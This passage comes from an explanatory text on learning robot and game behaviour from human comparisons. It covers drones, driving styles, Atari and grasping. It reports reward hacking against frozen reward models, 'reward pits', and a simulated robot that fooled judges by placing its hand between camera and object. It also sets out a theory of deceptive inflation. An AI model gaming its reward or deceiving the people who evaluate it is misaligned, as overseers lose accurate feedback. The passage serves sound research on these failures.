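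A neural network then learned to imitate the controller using only what a real drone can measure: its accelerations and rotations, and the movement of distinctive points in the camera image. The network flew the simulated drone itself while the controller corrected it, as with the acrobatic Unitree G1. Early in training, the program prevented crashes by ignoring the network's command whenever it differed too much from the controller's. The final data set contained 150 simulated flights.

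A physical drone flew the power loop, the barrel roll and the Matty flip (a backwards loop that begins with a half turn) without any further training. It completed all ten attempts at each manoeuvre, and the safety pilot never had to intervene. Reducing the camera picture to moving points was essential. In simulation, a network that received whole images completed 80 per cent of Matty flips against the background it had trained with, but none against new backgrounds.

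*Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) describes a program that demonstrated a different task, flying fast among obstacles. The program had a complete three-dimensional map of the scene and unlimited time to search for collision-free routes, neither of which a pilot has.

These are demonstrations only in a loose sense, since no person performs them. They don't require a skilled pilot, and they can include manoeuvres that only the best pilots could fly. But someone still has to specify the path, which is easy for a loop, since it is a circle, and much harder for a flight that should look graceful.

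### A race already has a score

Drone racing needs neither a demonstrator nor a judge, because the first drone to complete the course wins. Swift, the racing drone that Kaufmann and colleagues presented in 2023, learned by reinforcement learning from a reward with four parts:

reward = progress towards the next gate + view of the gate + smoothness of the commands − crash penalty.

Progress is the distance to the gate at the previous step minus the distance now. The second part rewards the drone for pointing its camera at the gate, because seeing the gate helps it work out where it is. Training took 100 million simulated steps, or 50 minutes on one workstation. The team then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, used the data to make the simulator more realistic, and trained the policy a little longer.

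The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. Three human champions had a week to practise on the course. Their drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's and took the same four kinds of command. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, and it flew the fastest race by half a second. It responded faster than the pilots, in 40 milliseconds, and had a sensor for accelerations that they could not feel. But its camera took 30 pictures a second, while theirs took 120. Swift could not recover from a crash as the pilots could, and a change of lighting might have made it fail. Of its ten defeats, four followed a collision with the opponent and four a collision with a gate.

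Swift gained much of its lead in the sharp turns, where it flew a tighter line than the champions. If it had learned only by copying them, it would have flown their wider turns.

Later drones have learned agile flight from camera images without first estimating their position and speed. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) cites two such projects from 2024 and notes that most reinforcement learning for quadrotors still depends on rewards that engineers write by hand.

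### Comparing power loops

By 2025, an engineer who wanted a power loop could record an expert, plan a path or write a reward. Merk and colleagues turned to comparisons because they also wanted the loop to look right. They argue that the small differences between a smooth loop and a jerky one are easier to see than to put into a formula. Their drone learned continuous power loops in simulation from 1,000 comparisons of 1.25-second clips.

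The usual reward model predicts a single number for each step and says nothing about how reliable that number is. Merk and colleagues train five networks and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the networks give one moment of a loop rewards of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and give another moment a reward of 1 each. Both moments have an average of 1, but the first has a spread (standard deviation) of 1.4 and the second a spread of zero. To score a clip, the program adds up the averages of all its steps to get *m*. It also adds up the squares of the spreads and takes the square root of the total to get *s*. The predicted probability that the judge prefers clip A to clip B is then

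P(A preferred) = Φ((*m*(A) − *m*(B)) / √(*s*(A)² + *s*(B)²)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. This replaces the Bradley-Terry formula from the backflip experiment. There, sums of 3 and 1 gave a probability of 0.88, however sure or unsure the model was. In the new formula the same sums give 0.92 if each clip has a spread of 1, and only 0.68 if each has a spread of 3. If the judge then chooses B, her answer adds 2.5 to the loss in the first case and 1.1 in the second. An unexpected answer thus counts for more when the networks were confident.

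The formula resembles the one Wilson and colleagues used in 2012, but their σ represented the judge's mistakes, whereas *s* represents uncertainty in networks that have not yet learned enough. When the judge finds two loops almost equally good, the five networks can still make identical predictions about them, and the formula will then treat her answer as more certain than it is. To keep the spread from shrinking to nothing, the training adds a penalty that holds its average close to 0.05 per step.

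The calculation also treats the errors at different steps as independent, which is probably too optimistic. A network that overrates one moment of a loop is likely to overrate the next. For a 60-step clip with a spread of 0.05 per step, independent errors give a total spread of 0.39. If each network made the same error at every step, the total spread would be 3.

Disagreement also encourages the drone to explore. During training, the policy receives

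reward = average prediction + |*X*|,

where *X* is a random number drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the networks' spread at that moment. Because the formula ignores the minus sign, disagreement always earns a bonus, on average 0.8 times the spread. The moment with predictions from −1 to 3 is therefore worth about 2.1 to the policy, and the undisputed moment is worth 1. This draws the drone towards situations that the networks rate differently. Clips from those situations then go to the judge, her answers settle the question, and the bonus disappears. Before each round of training, the program also tests all five networks on the newest answers and restarts the worst one from random values. This removes a network that has gone wrong and keeps the others from becoming too similar.

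### Scores from a simulated judge

Merk and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated judge that used a hand-written reward to answer all 1,000 comparisons. The reward was higher when the drone moved along a circle and lower when it left the plane of the loop or its commands were jerky. The researchers ran each version three times and averaged the best scores. They also tested the method on a simulated two-legged walker.

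| Training method | Power loop | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward, no comparisons | 432 ± 191 | 931 ± 12 |
| Standard comparison method | 239 ± 158 | 719 ± 9 |
| With the uncertainty formula | 281 ± 187 | 778 ± 66 |
| With the formula and the exploration bonus | 154 ± 174 | 829 ± 56 |
| With the formula, the bonus and restarts | 382 ± 81 | 815 ± 43 |

The full method reached 88.4 per cent of the score the drone achieved with the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2 per cent for the standard method. Chance could account for a good part of this gap, because each version had three runs and the results differed greatly between runs. The drone often failed to get past an initial half-flip, so a run tended to go either well or badly.

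Merk and colleagues credit the uncertainty formula and the exploration bonus with the largest gains. That holds for the walker, but for the drone, adding the bonus lowered the score from 281 to 154, below the standard method. The drone's score improved greatly only when the restarts were added. A badly trained network may have created disagreement where there was nothing to learn, sending the drone to the wrong places, but the experiment did not test this.

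### One human judge, who had written the reward

The person who had designed the hand-written reward then took over from the program as judge. This person judged 1,000 of the 1,064 pairs of clips shown and could not judge the other 64. Judging and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

The judge called the clips equal in 76 of the 1,000 answers. In the other 924, the judge preferred the clip with the higher reward 561 times, or 60.7 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Merk and colleagues conclude that hand-written rewards fail to capture what people value in a manoeuvre, since even the reward's own designer often disagreed with it.

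The figure has other possible explanations. The judge never saw the same pair twice, so it is unclear how consistent the judge's answers were. The program also favoured pairs on which its networks disagreed, and those may have been close calls. The reward counts jerky commands, which a viewer cannot see directly. Christiano and colleagues had removed the penalty on torque from their robot tasks for the same reason. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that viewers miss such quantities and that the camera angle affects viewers' impressions. A 1.25-second clip is also too short to show a whole loop of the size and speed that Kaufmann and colleagues had planned, so the judge often had to assess a manoeuvre from part of it. Having several independent judges each compare some pairs twice would show how much of the disagreement is due to the reward.

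The drone trained on the human answers has no score, because the only available score was the reward that the judge disagreed with. The judge chose which version of the policy to fly. Merk and colleagues then transferred four policies to a physical 220-gram drone: one trained on the hand-written reward, one trained with the standard comparison method, and two trained with their own method, one using simulated answers and the other using human answers. All four flew continuous power loops without further training. The flights show that a drone can learn a real loop from one person's comparisons, but not that the new method produces better flying than the standard one.

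The researchers also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons, using the same settings and without writing a reward. This is better evidence for the value of comparisons than the loop is, because a working reward existed for the loop. The researchers suggest that non-experts could teach new manoeuvres this way. That is plausible, since a spectator can tell a smooth figure of eight from a ragged one, but the judge in the measured experiment was a specialist.

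The helicopter learned a manoeuvre from an expert's flights in under an hour, less time than it took to teach one loop through comparisons. The machines and methods differ too much for this to be a fair test, but one would expect demonstrations to be faster when a good pilot is available. Comparisons become attractive when there is no such pilot, or when people want the drone to fly differently from the pilot.

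### Drivers who want a more careful car

Car driving separates these two conditions because most adults can demonstrate it. A car can record what they do with the wheel and pedals, so engineers have often assumed that a self-driving car should learn its owner's style from her driving. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested whether people would want that.

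Fifteen students drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals for 15 to 20 minutes. On a later day, they sat in it as passengers while the car handled four traffic situations in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. They didn't know that one of the styles was their own. The researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed out the wobbles on the expressway, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving by their trouble with the brakes. After each ride, participants rated how much they would like to use that style every day and how similar it was to their own driving. The researchers measured how defensive each style was using features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

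Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own in at least one situation, and overall participants preferred significantly more defensive driving than their own (p = 0.012). Within individual situations, the difference was significant in only two of the four: changing lanes behind a slow car with another approaching fast, and turning left at traffic lights. In a simpler lane change, several participants had driven more cautiously than the "defensive" car, and participants on average preferred bolder driving than their own.

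In each situation, between 80 and 93 per cent of them preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46 and 67 per cent had identified the wrong one. The defensiveness of the style they took for their own correlated strongly with that of the style they preferred (0.86), but only weakly with that of their actual driving (0.40). One participant, watching a replay of their own lane change, complained that the car left "more than I would have probably".

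The correlation may be strong partly because people are inclined to call a ride they like their own. Basu and colleagues also tested few people, nearly all of them under 25, in a simulator that did not move. They offered only four styles, so the one each person liked best may not be the style that person would like most overall.

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a much more realistic simulator, a complete car cabin on a moving platform. They recruited 42 people, but ten had to stop because of motion sickness. The remaining 32 rode along a winding country road with oncoming trucks, in clear weather and in rain. The car drove in a passive style, drove in a sporty style, kept exactly to the middle of the lane, or replayed the participant's own steering. The simulator controlled the speed even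 while participants were steering, so a replay reproduced their steering but not the speed they would have chosen.

On average, participants rated their satisfaction at 8.3 out of 10 for the passive style, 7.9 for the middle of the lane, 7.0 for their own steering and 5.7 for the sporty style. The difference between the passive style and their own steering was highly significant. At the end of the study, only 18 per cent said they had clearly recognised the replay of their own steering.

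However, people may have disliked their replays simply because the steering was less smooth. Researchers had secretly recorded them on a drive supposedly meant for learning the route, so the replays probably include some hesitant steering by people new to the road and the simulator, while the passive style came from a program that steered smoothly. Haselberger and colleagues also describe earlier research as inconclusive, because some studies found that people do prefer their own style. The safest reading is that many passengers want a calmer ride than they would give themselves, but that this varies with the person and the situation.

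A driver knows when she is about to brake and can stop a manoeuvre that begins to feel wrong. As a passenger she can do neither, so she can reasonably want more distance to the car in front than she leaves when driving. Her recorded driving is a skilled and accurate demonstration of how she drives, but not of how she wants to be driven. Inverse reinforcement learning would have the same problem as plain copying, because it infers the reward from how she drives. The helicopter method would not help either. Oku's flights differed from what he wanted because of errors that varied between attempts, so the program could remove them by combining several recordings. Combining five recordings of the same driver would only show more clearly how she drives. To find out how she wants to be driven, someone has to let her ride as a passenger and ask which ride she prefers.

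## Atari games: when the machine produces nothing worth preferring

A passenger can say which ride she prefers because the car can already drive. But a machine that learns a video game from comparisons usually starts by playing randomly, and in some games every random attempt is so bad that a judge has no reason to prefer one over another. People can easily demonstrate these games, though, because they need only a joystick and a button.

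The games come from Atari's home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. Researchers now run them in the Arcade Learning Environment, a program in which a policy receives the screen image and picks one of 18 combinations of joystick direction and button. Ordinary reinforcement learning can use the game's score as the reward, but to test comparisons, researchers hide the score from the learner, as they did with the simulated robots.

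### Seven games and 5,500 comparisons

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues tried the method that taught the backflip on seven Atari games. They blacked out the part of the screen that shows the score and did not signal to the learner when it lost a life. For each game, contractors compared about 5,500 pairs of 1.7-second clips. In separate runs, a simulated judge chose the clip with more points.

With 3,300 simulated answers, the machine matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert it eventually came close but learned more slowly. On Breakout and Space Invaders it never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, though it improved considerably and often cleared the first level of Space Invaders.

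Human answers mostly worked as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 human answers often worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suspect that human answers did worse because the contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, and worked at irregular times, which left too many answers about the same stage of training. The human results again come from a single run per game, while the simulated results are averages over three runs.

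With human judges, the machine did worst on Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour. The machine never learned to clear the first level. The researchers think short clips of this game may be confusing and hard to judge.

Human judging worked unexpectedly well in Enduro, where the player has to overtake other cars. Random driving seldom achieves this, so the machine had trouble getting started with both ordinary reinforcement learning and the simulated judge. Human judges tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, even when the machine had not yet passed one. With their answers, the machine did better than the same learning algorithm did with the game's score.

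Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computer time.

### Five minutes at the joystick

The contractors had to play a game for five minutes before judging it. According to their written instructions, short clips often do not show clearly what a game is about, especially to someone who has never played it. The instructions also listed good and bad events. In Seaquest, for example, shooting fish and enemy submarines is good, and running out of air is very bad.

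These judges had therefore played the games as well as watched them. Even five minutes of play is long enough to discover that the submarine in Seaquest must surface for air, which a clip of under two seconds may never show. Christiano and colleagues report no test with judges who had not played, so it is unclear how much the practice helped. Judges cannot practice this way with a robot that people are unable to operate.

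### The key that nobody sees

A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained a machine to play nine games, with and without recordings of an expert player. They kept six of the seven earlier games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because a machine rarely stumbles on anything useful in them. Each run lasted 50 million steps, more than 900 hours of play, and used up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a simulated judge made the comparisons.

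In Montezuma's Revenge, the player steers an explorer through an underground temple. The player earns the first points by collecting a key on the far side of the first room. To reach it, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, swing across on a rope, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull and climb back up. Most random sequences of moves kill him near the start.

With comparisons alone, the machine made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. On Hero, giving it more comparisons did not help.

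As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose one early clip in 10,000 contains the step that matters, such as picking up the key. The judge sees 13,600 clips over the full 6,800 comparisons, so she can expect to see the key picked up about 1.4 times, and she has a one-in-four chance of never seeing it. In the other comparisons, neither clip earns any points, so the two are tied on the step that matters.

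A tie carries some information, because it means the judge found two clips equally good. Christiano and colleagues found ties useful as long as they were not too common, and ties never made up a large majority in their seven games. But a reward model that predicts zero for every situation fits a tie perfectly, because it gives each clip a one-half probability of being preferred. The model therefore learns almost nothing from thousands of ties. Ibarz and colleagues confirm that the simulated judge called a high proportion of pairs equal in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

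When none of the clips is worth preferring, people's judgments give the machine no guidance on how to change its play, and the next clips are no better than the last. Choosing more cleverly which clips to ask about cannot solve this, because a program can only choose among clips that exist.

The learning algorithm also affects which behaviors the machine discovers. In Enduro, the 2017 algorithm scored nothing from 5,500 simulated answers. Ibarz and colleagues used a different algorithm, deep Q-learning, and scored 1,600 from 6,800 answers without any demonstration. A failure to explore is therefore partly due to the algorithm, and a better one may produce something for the judge to prefer.

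### Adding an expert's games

Ibarz and colleagues had recordings of a professional game tester playing three to nine rounds of each game, and they first trained the policy to copy him. The policy was a network that estimates how much future reward each possible move will bring and usually makes the move with the highest estimate. Training pushed the estimate for the tester's move above the estimates for all other moves by a fixed margin.

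The machine then played by itself, a judge compared clips of its play, and the reward model learned from the answers. After a second round of copying the expert, the machine practised with the predicted reward while the judge kept answering. The memory from which the policy learned kept the expert's moves permanently but dropped the machine's own oldest moves.

In some runs, the program also produced comparisons without asking anyone. It paired each clip from the machine's first games with a random clip of the expert's play and recorded the expert's as better. The 500 pairs that the judge saw at the start contained 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 comparisons.

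The demonstrations solved much of the exploration problem because they took the machine to places it would not have reached by chance. If copying the expert raised the share of clips with the key from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the judge in the illustration would see the key about 136 times instead of 1.4. The demonstrations only had to help the machine produce clips worth comparing, even if it did not yet play well. One demonstration did the same for the robot arm in DemPref.

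The table gives average scores, all with a simulated judge and the full 6,800 comparisons. The runs with demonstrations include the automatic comparisons. The last column shows the same learner with demonstrations and the game's own score as its reward.

| Game | Expert | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations | Game score and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
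| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not given | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |

Demonstrations helped greatly in the first four games. Even a fifth of the recordings, typically a single round, made a significant difference. In Qbert, training with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons beat training with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Across all nine games, Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, counting the time the expert spent playing.

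Combining demonstrations with comparisons did not fully solve the problem, however. In Montezuma's Revenge, the machine got less than a tenth of the expert's score. Most of that shortfall has little to do with comparisons, since the machine reached only 4,640 even with the real score. In Private Eye, adding comparisons to the demonstrations made the machine play worse than copying the expert alone, unless the program also used the automatic comparisons.

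In Seaquest, the machine failed for a different reason. It never learned to bring its submarine to the surface, because the penalty for ending a game early was small and it more than made up for that by shooting for longer. Rescuing divers earns much more than shooting, but comparisons convey the size of a reward poorly. A judge gives the same answer whether the two clips earn 10 and 11 points or 10 and 100. To learn the difference, the reward model needs other pairs whose rewards lie in between.

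### When the expert plays badly

Demonstrations are less useful when the demonstrator is weak. In Pong, a player's score is the number of points he wins minus the number he loses. The expert scored between −12 and 0, with an average of −8, while the machine averaged 19 out of a possible 21. In Enduro, the expert scored between 383 and 803, and the machine scored 1,200.

Ibarz and colleagues call this superhuman performance, but it means only that the machine beat this particular tester. It still shows an advantage of comparisons, because a machine that copied him perfectly would have lost at Pong. The machine's average score in the table was also higher than his at Breakout, but the researchers do not claim superhuman performance in that game, where scores varied a great deal from run to run.

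In Enduro, the machine scored higher without the expert's recordings. In Breakout, strong players knock a tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it. The expert never did this, and automatic comparisons that marked his play as better lowered the machine's score.

The researchers tried to limit such harm by gradually reducing the pressure to copy the expert. This helped in Enduro but lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the machine still needed the expert's example. The same setting cannot suit both kinds of game, and an engineer without a score to check against would have to guess which kind she has.

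### Reward pits

The simulated judge compares clips only by points, so it rates two clips with no points as equal. A person can see that one explorer is heading for the key while the other is jumping on the spot, and can prefer the first. Human judges encouraged progress in this way in Enduro in 2017, and it worked. Ibarz and colleagues expected it to help in the games that are hard to explore.

Contractors judged the machine's attempts at all nine games, and the machine also learned from an expert's demonstrations. Their feedback led to better play than the simulated judge's only in BeamRider. The results were about the same in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method failed with human judges despite the demonstrations.

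The contractors had preferred clips in which the explorer seemed to be heading somewhere. This led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the machine collects predicted reward by repeating something useless.

A made-up example shows how encouragement can do this. Suppose the judge prefers clips in which the explorer climbs down the ladder, because the key lies that way. The reward model learns to give one point for each step down and nothing for each step up. The explorer can then climb up and down the same ten steps repeatedly, earning ten points on each descent. He would stop earning these points if he went on towards the skull, so he stays on the ladder.

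The racing drone's reward for progress avoids this problem. The drone gains reward for getting closer to the gate and loses the same amount for flying away, so going back and forth earns it nothing. A judge could get the same effect by marking down every step up the ladder as firmly as she approved every step down, but few people would think to do this.

The judge also can't easily notice the repetition. In a 1.7-second clip, the explorer's fiftieth trip down the ladder looks just like his first. As in 2017, the instructions limited contractors to judging what happened within the clip. Longer clips would show the repetition. Encouragement is safer in Enduro because the goal of the game is to keep overtaking cars.

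Judges can also cause trouble when their preferences differ from the game's scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the explorer died, which the score does not punish. The machine became passive, since an explorer who stands still is less likely to die. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the machine could sometimes benefit from letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit. The judges' individual answers were reasonable in each case.

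The contractors also made plain mistakes, answering 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons wrongly. When Ibarz and colleagues gave the simulated judge a similar error rate, performance hardly fell in most games but fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because so few of its comparisons are informative. If only 100 of 6,800 answers concern the key, a few hundred false preferences among the ties can outweigh them.

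The finding that comparisons alone produce no progress in Montezuma's Revenge comes from tests with a simulated judge that used only points. The 2018 study did not test human judges without demonstrations. A patient person who knew about reward pits might guide the explorer to the key one stage at a time, as Kompatscher and colleagues recommend for a robot learning to walk, though the contractors' results suggest this would be difficult.

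### What happens when the judging stops

A reward model can also fail because the judge stopped too soon. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the machine sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of strokes.

Early in training, the machine loses nearly every point, so the first clips show few points that it wins. The reward model learns to penalize losing points but not to reward winning them. The machine then gets good at not losing points and plays long rallies, which no early clip contained. If the judge were still comparing clips, she would see two of these scoreless rallies, and she would prefer any clip in which the machine won a point to either one.

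Ibarz and colleagues ran a stricter test. For each game, they took the reward model that had learned from comparisons throughout their most successful run, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. One would expect this policy to learn more easily than the original, which had to learn while its reward kept changing.

The new policy did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose steadily while the real score collapsed, which is reward hacking with a learned reward. The policy had found behaviour that the frozen reward model mistakenly rated highly.

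Part of the explanation is that the reward models matched the score fairly well over a minute of play but less well over a second or two. If a model begins to predict reward slightly before the explorer touches the key, the error hardly matters over a whole game, because he normally goes on to pick it up. But a policy trained to maximize predicted reward can learn to stay just short of the key and keep collecting that reward indefinitely.

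While judging continues, such tricks tend to correct themselves. If the machine begins to hover, the judge sees clips of it and prefers almost anything else, so the model learns to predict less reward for hovering. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops of this kind, especially when the judge's answers contained errors, but they saw lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. The correction works only if the judge can see that something is wrong. Because it also depends on continued judging, an engineer can't treat a reward model as finished and hand it over to train another machine.

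### Exploration without demonstrations

Since 2018, researchers have mostly tried to make the machine explore better by itself. In *PEBBLE*, the early exploration that helped teach the backflip takes the place of demonstrations, because suitable ones are hard to obtain. At this stage the robot learns from

reward = log(distance to the *k*-th most similar situation so far).

A robot gets more reward for reaching an unusual posture than for twitching in one spot, because twitching produces states similar to many already in its memory. In tests on a four-legged robot, this early exploration sped up learning and improved the final result. It also helped the older 2017 method on two of the three walking and running tasks.

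Rewarding novelty alone takes no account of what the judge wants. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a bonus for situations where the predictions of three reward models differed, and reduced it as training went on. The drone that learned power loops was later trained with a similar bonus. When a simulated robot arm learned to sweep an object into a hole from 10,000 simulated answers, it succeeded 80 per cent of the time without the bonus and 100 per cent with it. But the 80 per cent was an average over five runs with a spread of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give, so the whole improvement may be due to one unlucky run.

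Disagreement between reward models can also disappear too early. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) found in *PB²* that separately trained reward models soon become nearly identical, so following them produces little new behaviour. Clips can therefore become hard to rank late in training too, when a single policy that follows the current reward model produces increasingly similar clips and the judge learns nothing from comparing them.

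Driss and colleagues train three policies at once. One follows the reward model. The other two also earn a bonus when a classifier can tell, from the situation a policy has reached, which of the three is playing. The bonus applies only while their predicted reward stays above 90 per cent of the first policy's, so they cannot earn it just by playing badly. In a simple navigation task, a competing method with one policy was still stuck in the wrong region after 20 comparisons, while the three policies together had found the way to the goal.

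The benefit to their scores was more modest. In the navigation task, the three policies averaged −211 after four comparisons, while the single policy averaged −406. After ten, the single policy was slightly ahead, at −112 against −127. The advantage of three policies was clearer when the simulated judge answered at random whenever two clips were almost equally good. Under that condition, a walking robot scored about 750 with three policies and 400 with one. Clips that differ clearly are easier to judge, which would probably help a person as well.

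The most recent approach lets the machine plan its exploration. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to predict how the robot and its surroundings will respond to each action. The program simulates many sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest total of predicted reward and uncertainty. That uncertainty covers the reward, the physics and what will happen after the planned sequence ends.

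On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the full method's success rate averaged 76 per cent over training, compared with 61 per cent for the method of Liang and colleagues. The full method also favours promising but uncertain clips when it picks questions for the judge. Planning with neither this selection nor the bonus for uncertainty reached 63 per cent. Adding only the bonus raised that to 69 per cent, so exploring accounts for only about half of the full method's gain over plain planning. Hammering a nail remained hard, with a success rate of 30 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the older method. A simulated judge again answered all the questions.

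These methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. *LEMUR* (2026) still describes uninformative questions after a random start as a weakness of the standard approach, and it uses the same kind of early exploration as *PEBBLE*. None of the four experiments included Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Success with robots may not carry over to these games, because similar joint angles usually mean similar postures, whereas two Atari screens can differ in thousands of pixels just because the background flickers, and differ less when a key is missing.

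Bonuses for novelty can even reward a machine for learning nothing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) examines a bonus of 1/√(*N* + 1), where *N* is how often the machine has made the same observation before. A new observation earns 1, and one it has made 99 times before earns 0.1. If the machine can switch on a display of random symbols, it earns more in the long run by watching the display than by inspecting something from which it could learn about the world.

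Novelty bonuses have worked in Montezuma's Revenge when the machine also received the game's score. In 2018 Burda and colleagues used this approach to train an agent that beat the average human score without demonstrations. Combining such a bonus with comparisons might get the machine to the key, and a human or simulated judge could then guide it from there. But exploration only supplies clips to compare, and a human judge would still have to avoid creating reward pits.

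### When a recording is cheaper than more judging

An engineer who wants a machine to play Montezuma's Revenge can record someone who plays it well instead of waiting for better exploration methods. The expert's five recorded rounds took about 20 minutes in total. Answering the 6,800 comparisons would take a person about nine hours at the rate Ibarz and colleagues assume, 750 an hour, and the machine learned nothing from the comparisons without the recordings.

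How hard a task is for a person to perform is a poor guide to how often a machine will stumble on the first step towards it. A person cannot easily supply the torques for the Hopper's backflip, but a Hopper that falls over at random sometimes falls backwards, which gives a judge something to encourage. In Montezuma's Revenge, moving the joystick is easy for a person, but a machine making random moves almost never reaches the key, so the judge has almost no progress to reward.

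The judge's early answers are a rough guide to whether a demonstration would help. If she calls nearly every pair equal, more such comparisons will probably be useless, and even one recorded round by a competent player is likely to help more. If she can already choose between attempts, as in Pong and Enduro, a recording may add nothing or may teach the machine the player's bad habits.

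## The grasp that only looked real: when judges cannot see what matters

The judges of the Atari games saw the same picture as the machine, but a video of a robot shows only two of the three dimensions it works in. In 2017 OpenAI used comparisons to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, and the judges mistook this for a grasp.

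OpenAI's account is two sentences and a short animation. It doesn't include how many judges made the mistake or how many comparisons they gave, so it shows that the mistake can happen but not how often.

A camera records the direction light comes from but not the distance it has travelled, so everything on a straight line from the lens lands on the same spot in the picture. If an object is 80 centimetres from the camera and the hand stops 5 centimetres in front of the object, the hand looks about 7 per cent larger than it would at the object, which few people would notice in a clip of a second or two.

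### How training produces a false grasp

Early in training the hand mostly misses, and a sensible judge prefers clips in which it gets closer to the object. But a hand between the camera and the object looks closer in the picture than one beside the object, so she prefers the hand in front.

The reward model learns to predict the judge's choices, including the wrong ones, so giving it the exact positions of hand and object from the simulator does not help. If she likes a hand in front of the object as much as a hand around it, the best-fitting model gives both the same reward.

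The policy then has two ways to earn that reward. A real grasp requires the robot to put its fingers on both sides of the object and close them without knocking it over, while a false one only requires it to move its hand to some point on the line between the camera and the object. Random variation will usually produce the false grasp first, and once that earns the full reward, training does not push the robot toward anything harder. Attempts at a real grasp may even score worse on average, because the judge can see when they knock the object over.

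In the Atari games, continued judging tended to correct such tricks because the judge could see them. Here the trick looks like success to her, so further comparisons strengthen the mistake.

OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture to help judges estimate depth, and reports that this dealt with the problem. But someone first had to notice the trick and work out which cue was missing. That is fairly easy in a simulator, where an engineer can turn the camera or read off the positions. The lines also show only where the hand is. Fingers resting against an object look much the same as fingers holding it, at least until the hand moves away.

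### Forces that judges cannot see

In the same research, Christiano and colleagues also dropped the robots' penalty on large torques, which viewers cannot see. This was fair, since the simulated judge would otherwise have used information that no person had. But it means the experiment measured how well people can teach the visible part of the task.

The owner of a physical robot has good reasons to care about torque, because it uses energy and wears out gears. Rapid small corrections at a joint can take large torques and barely show on video. An engineer can put the penalty back as a formula,

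reward = predicted preference − *c* × (torque)²,

and leave everything else to the judge. Somebody still has to choose *c*, and a person watching clips cannot help with that.

Force often decides whether a robot succeeds at a contact task, while torque is secondary in locomotion. As the KineDex experiments showed, a finger's position on a bottle does not reveal how hard it presses, so a judge who sees only the finger has no basis for preferring the firmer grip. Lifting the bottle would reveal a weak grip, but some failures stay hidden for longer. A screw at half the required tightness looks finished, and so does a plug that has not quite clicked into its socket.

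### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what training does when the judge sees only part of what happens. In their model, each run of the machine has a true total reward *G*. The judge sees some observations of the run, considers which runs could have produced them, and averages *G* over those runs, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. The result, *G*(obs), is what the run looks worth to her. She chooses between two runs by the same exponential formula as in the backflip experiment, but with *G*(obs) in place of the true reward.

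She can be wrong in two directions:

overestimation *E*⁺ = max(0, *G*(obs) − *G*)

underestimation *E*⁻ = max(0, *G* − *G*(obs)).

A policy's average true reward over all its runs is *J*, and its average apparent reward is *J*(obs). Lang and colleagues compare the policy that training produces with the best policy, the one with the highest *J*. The trained policy shows *deceptive inflation* if both its average overestimation and its *J*(obs) are higher than the best policy's. It shows *overjustification* if both its average underestimation and its *J* are lower than the best policy's. Neither definition requires the machine to intend anything.

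They prove that if training selects a worse policy over the best one, at least one of these two things has happened. For any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals *J*(obs) − *J*. The trained policy looks better than the best one but is worse, so its difference is larger. That is possible only if it has more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a fixed observation for every situation.

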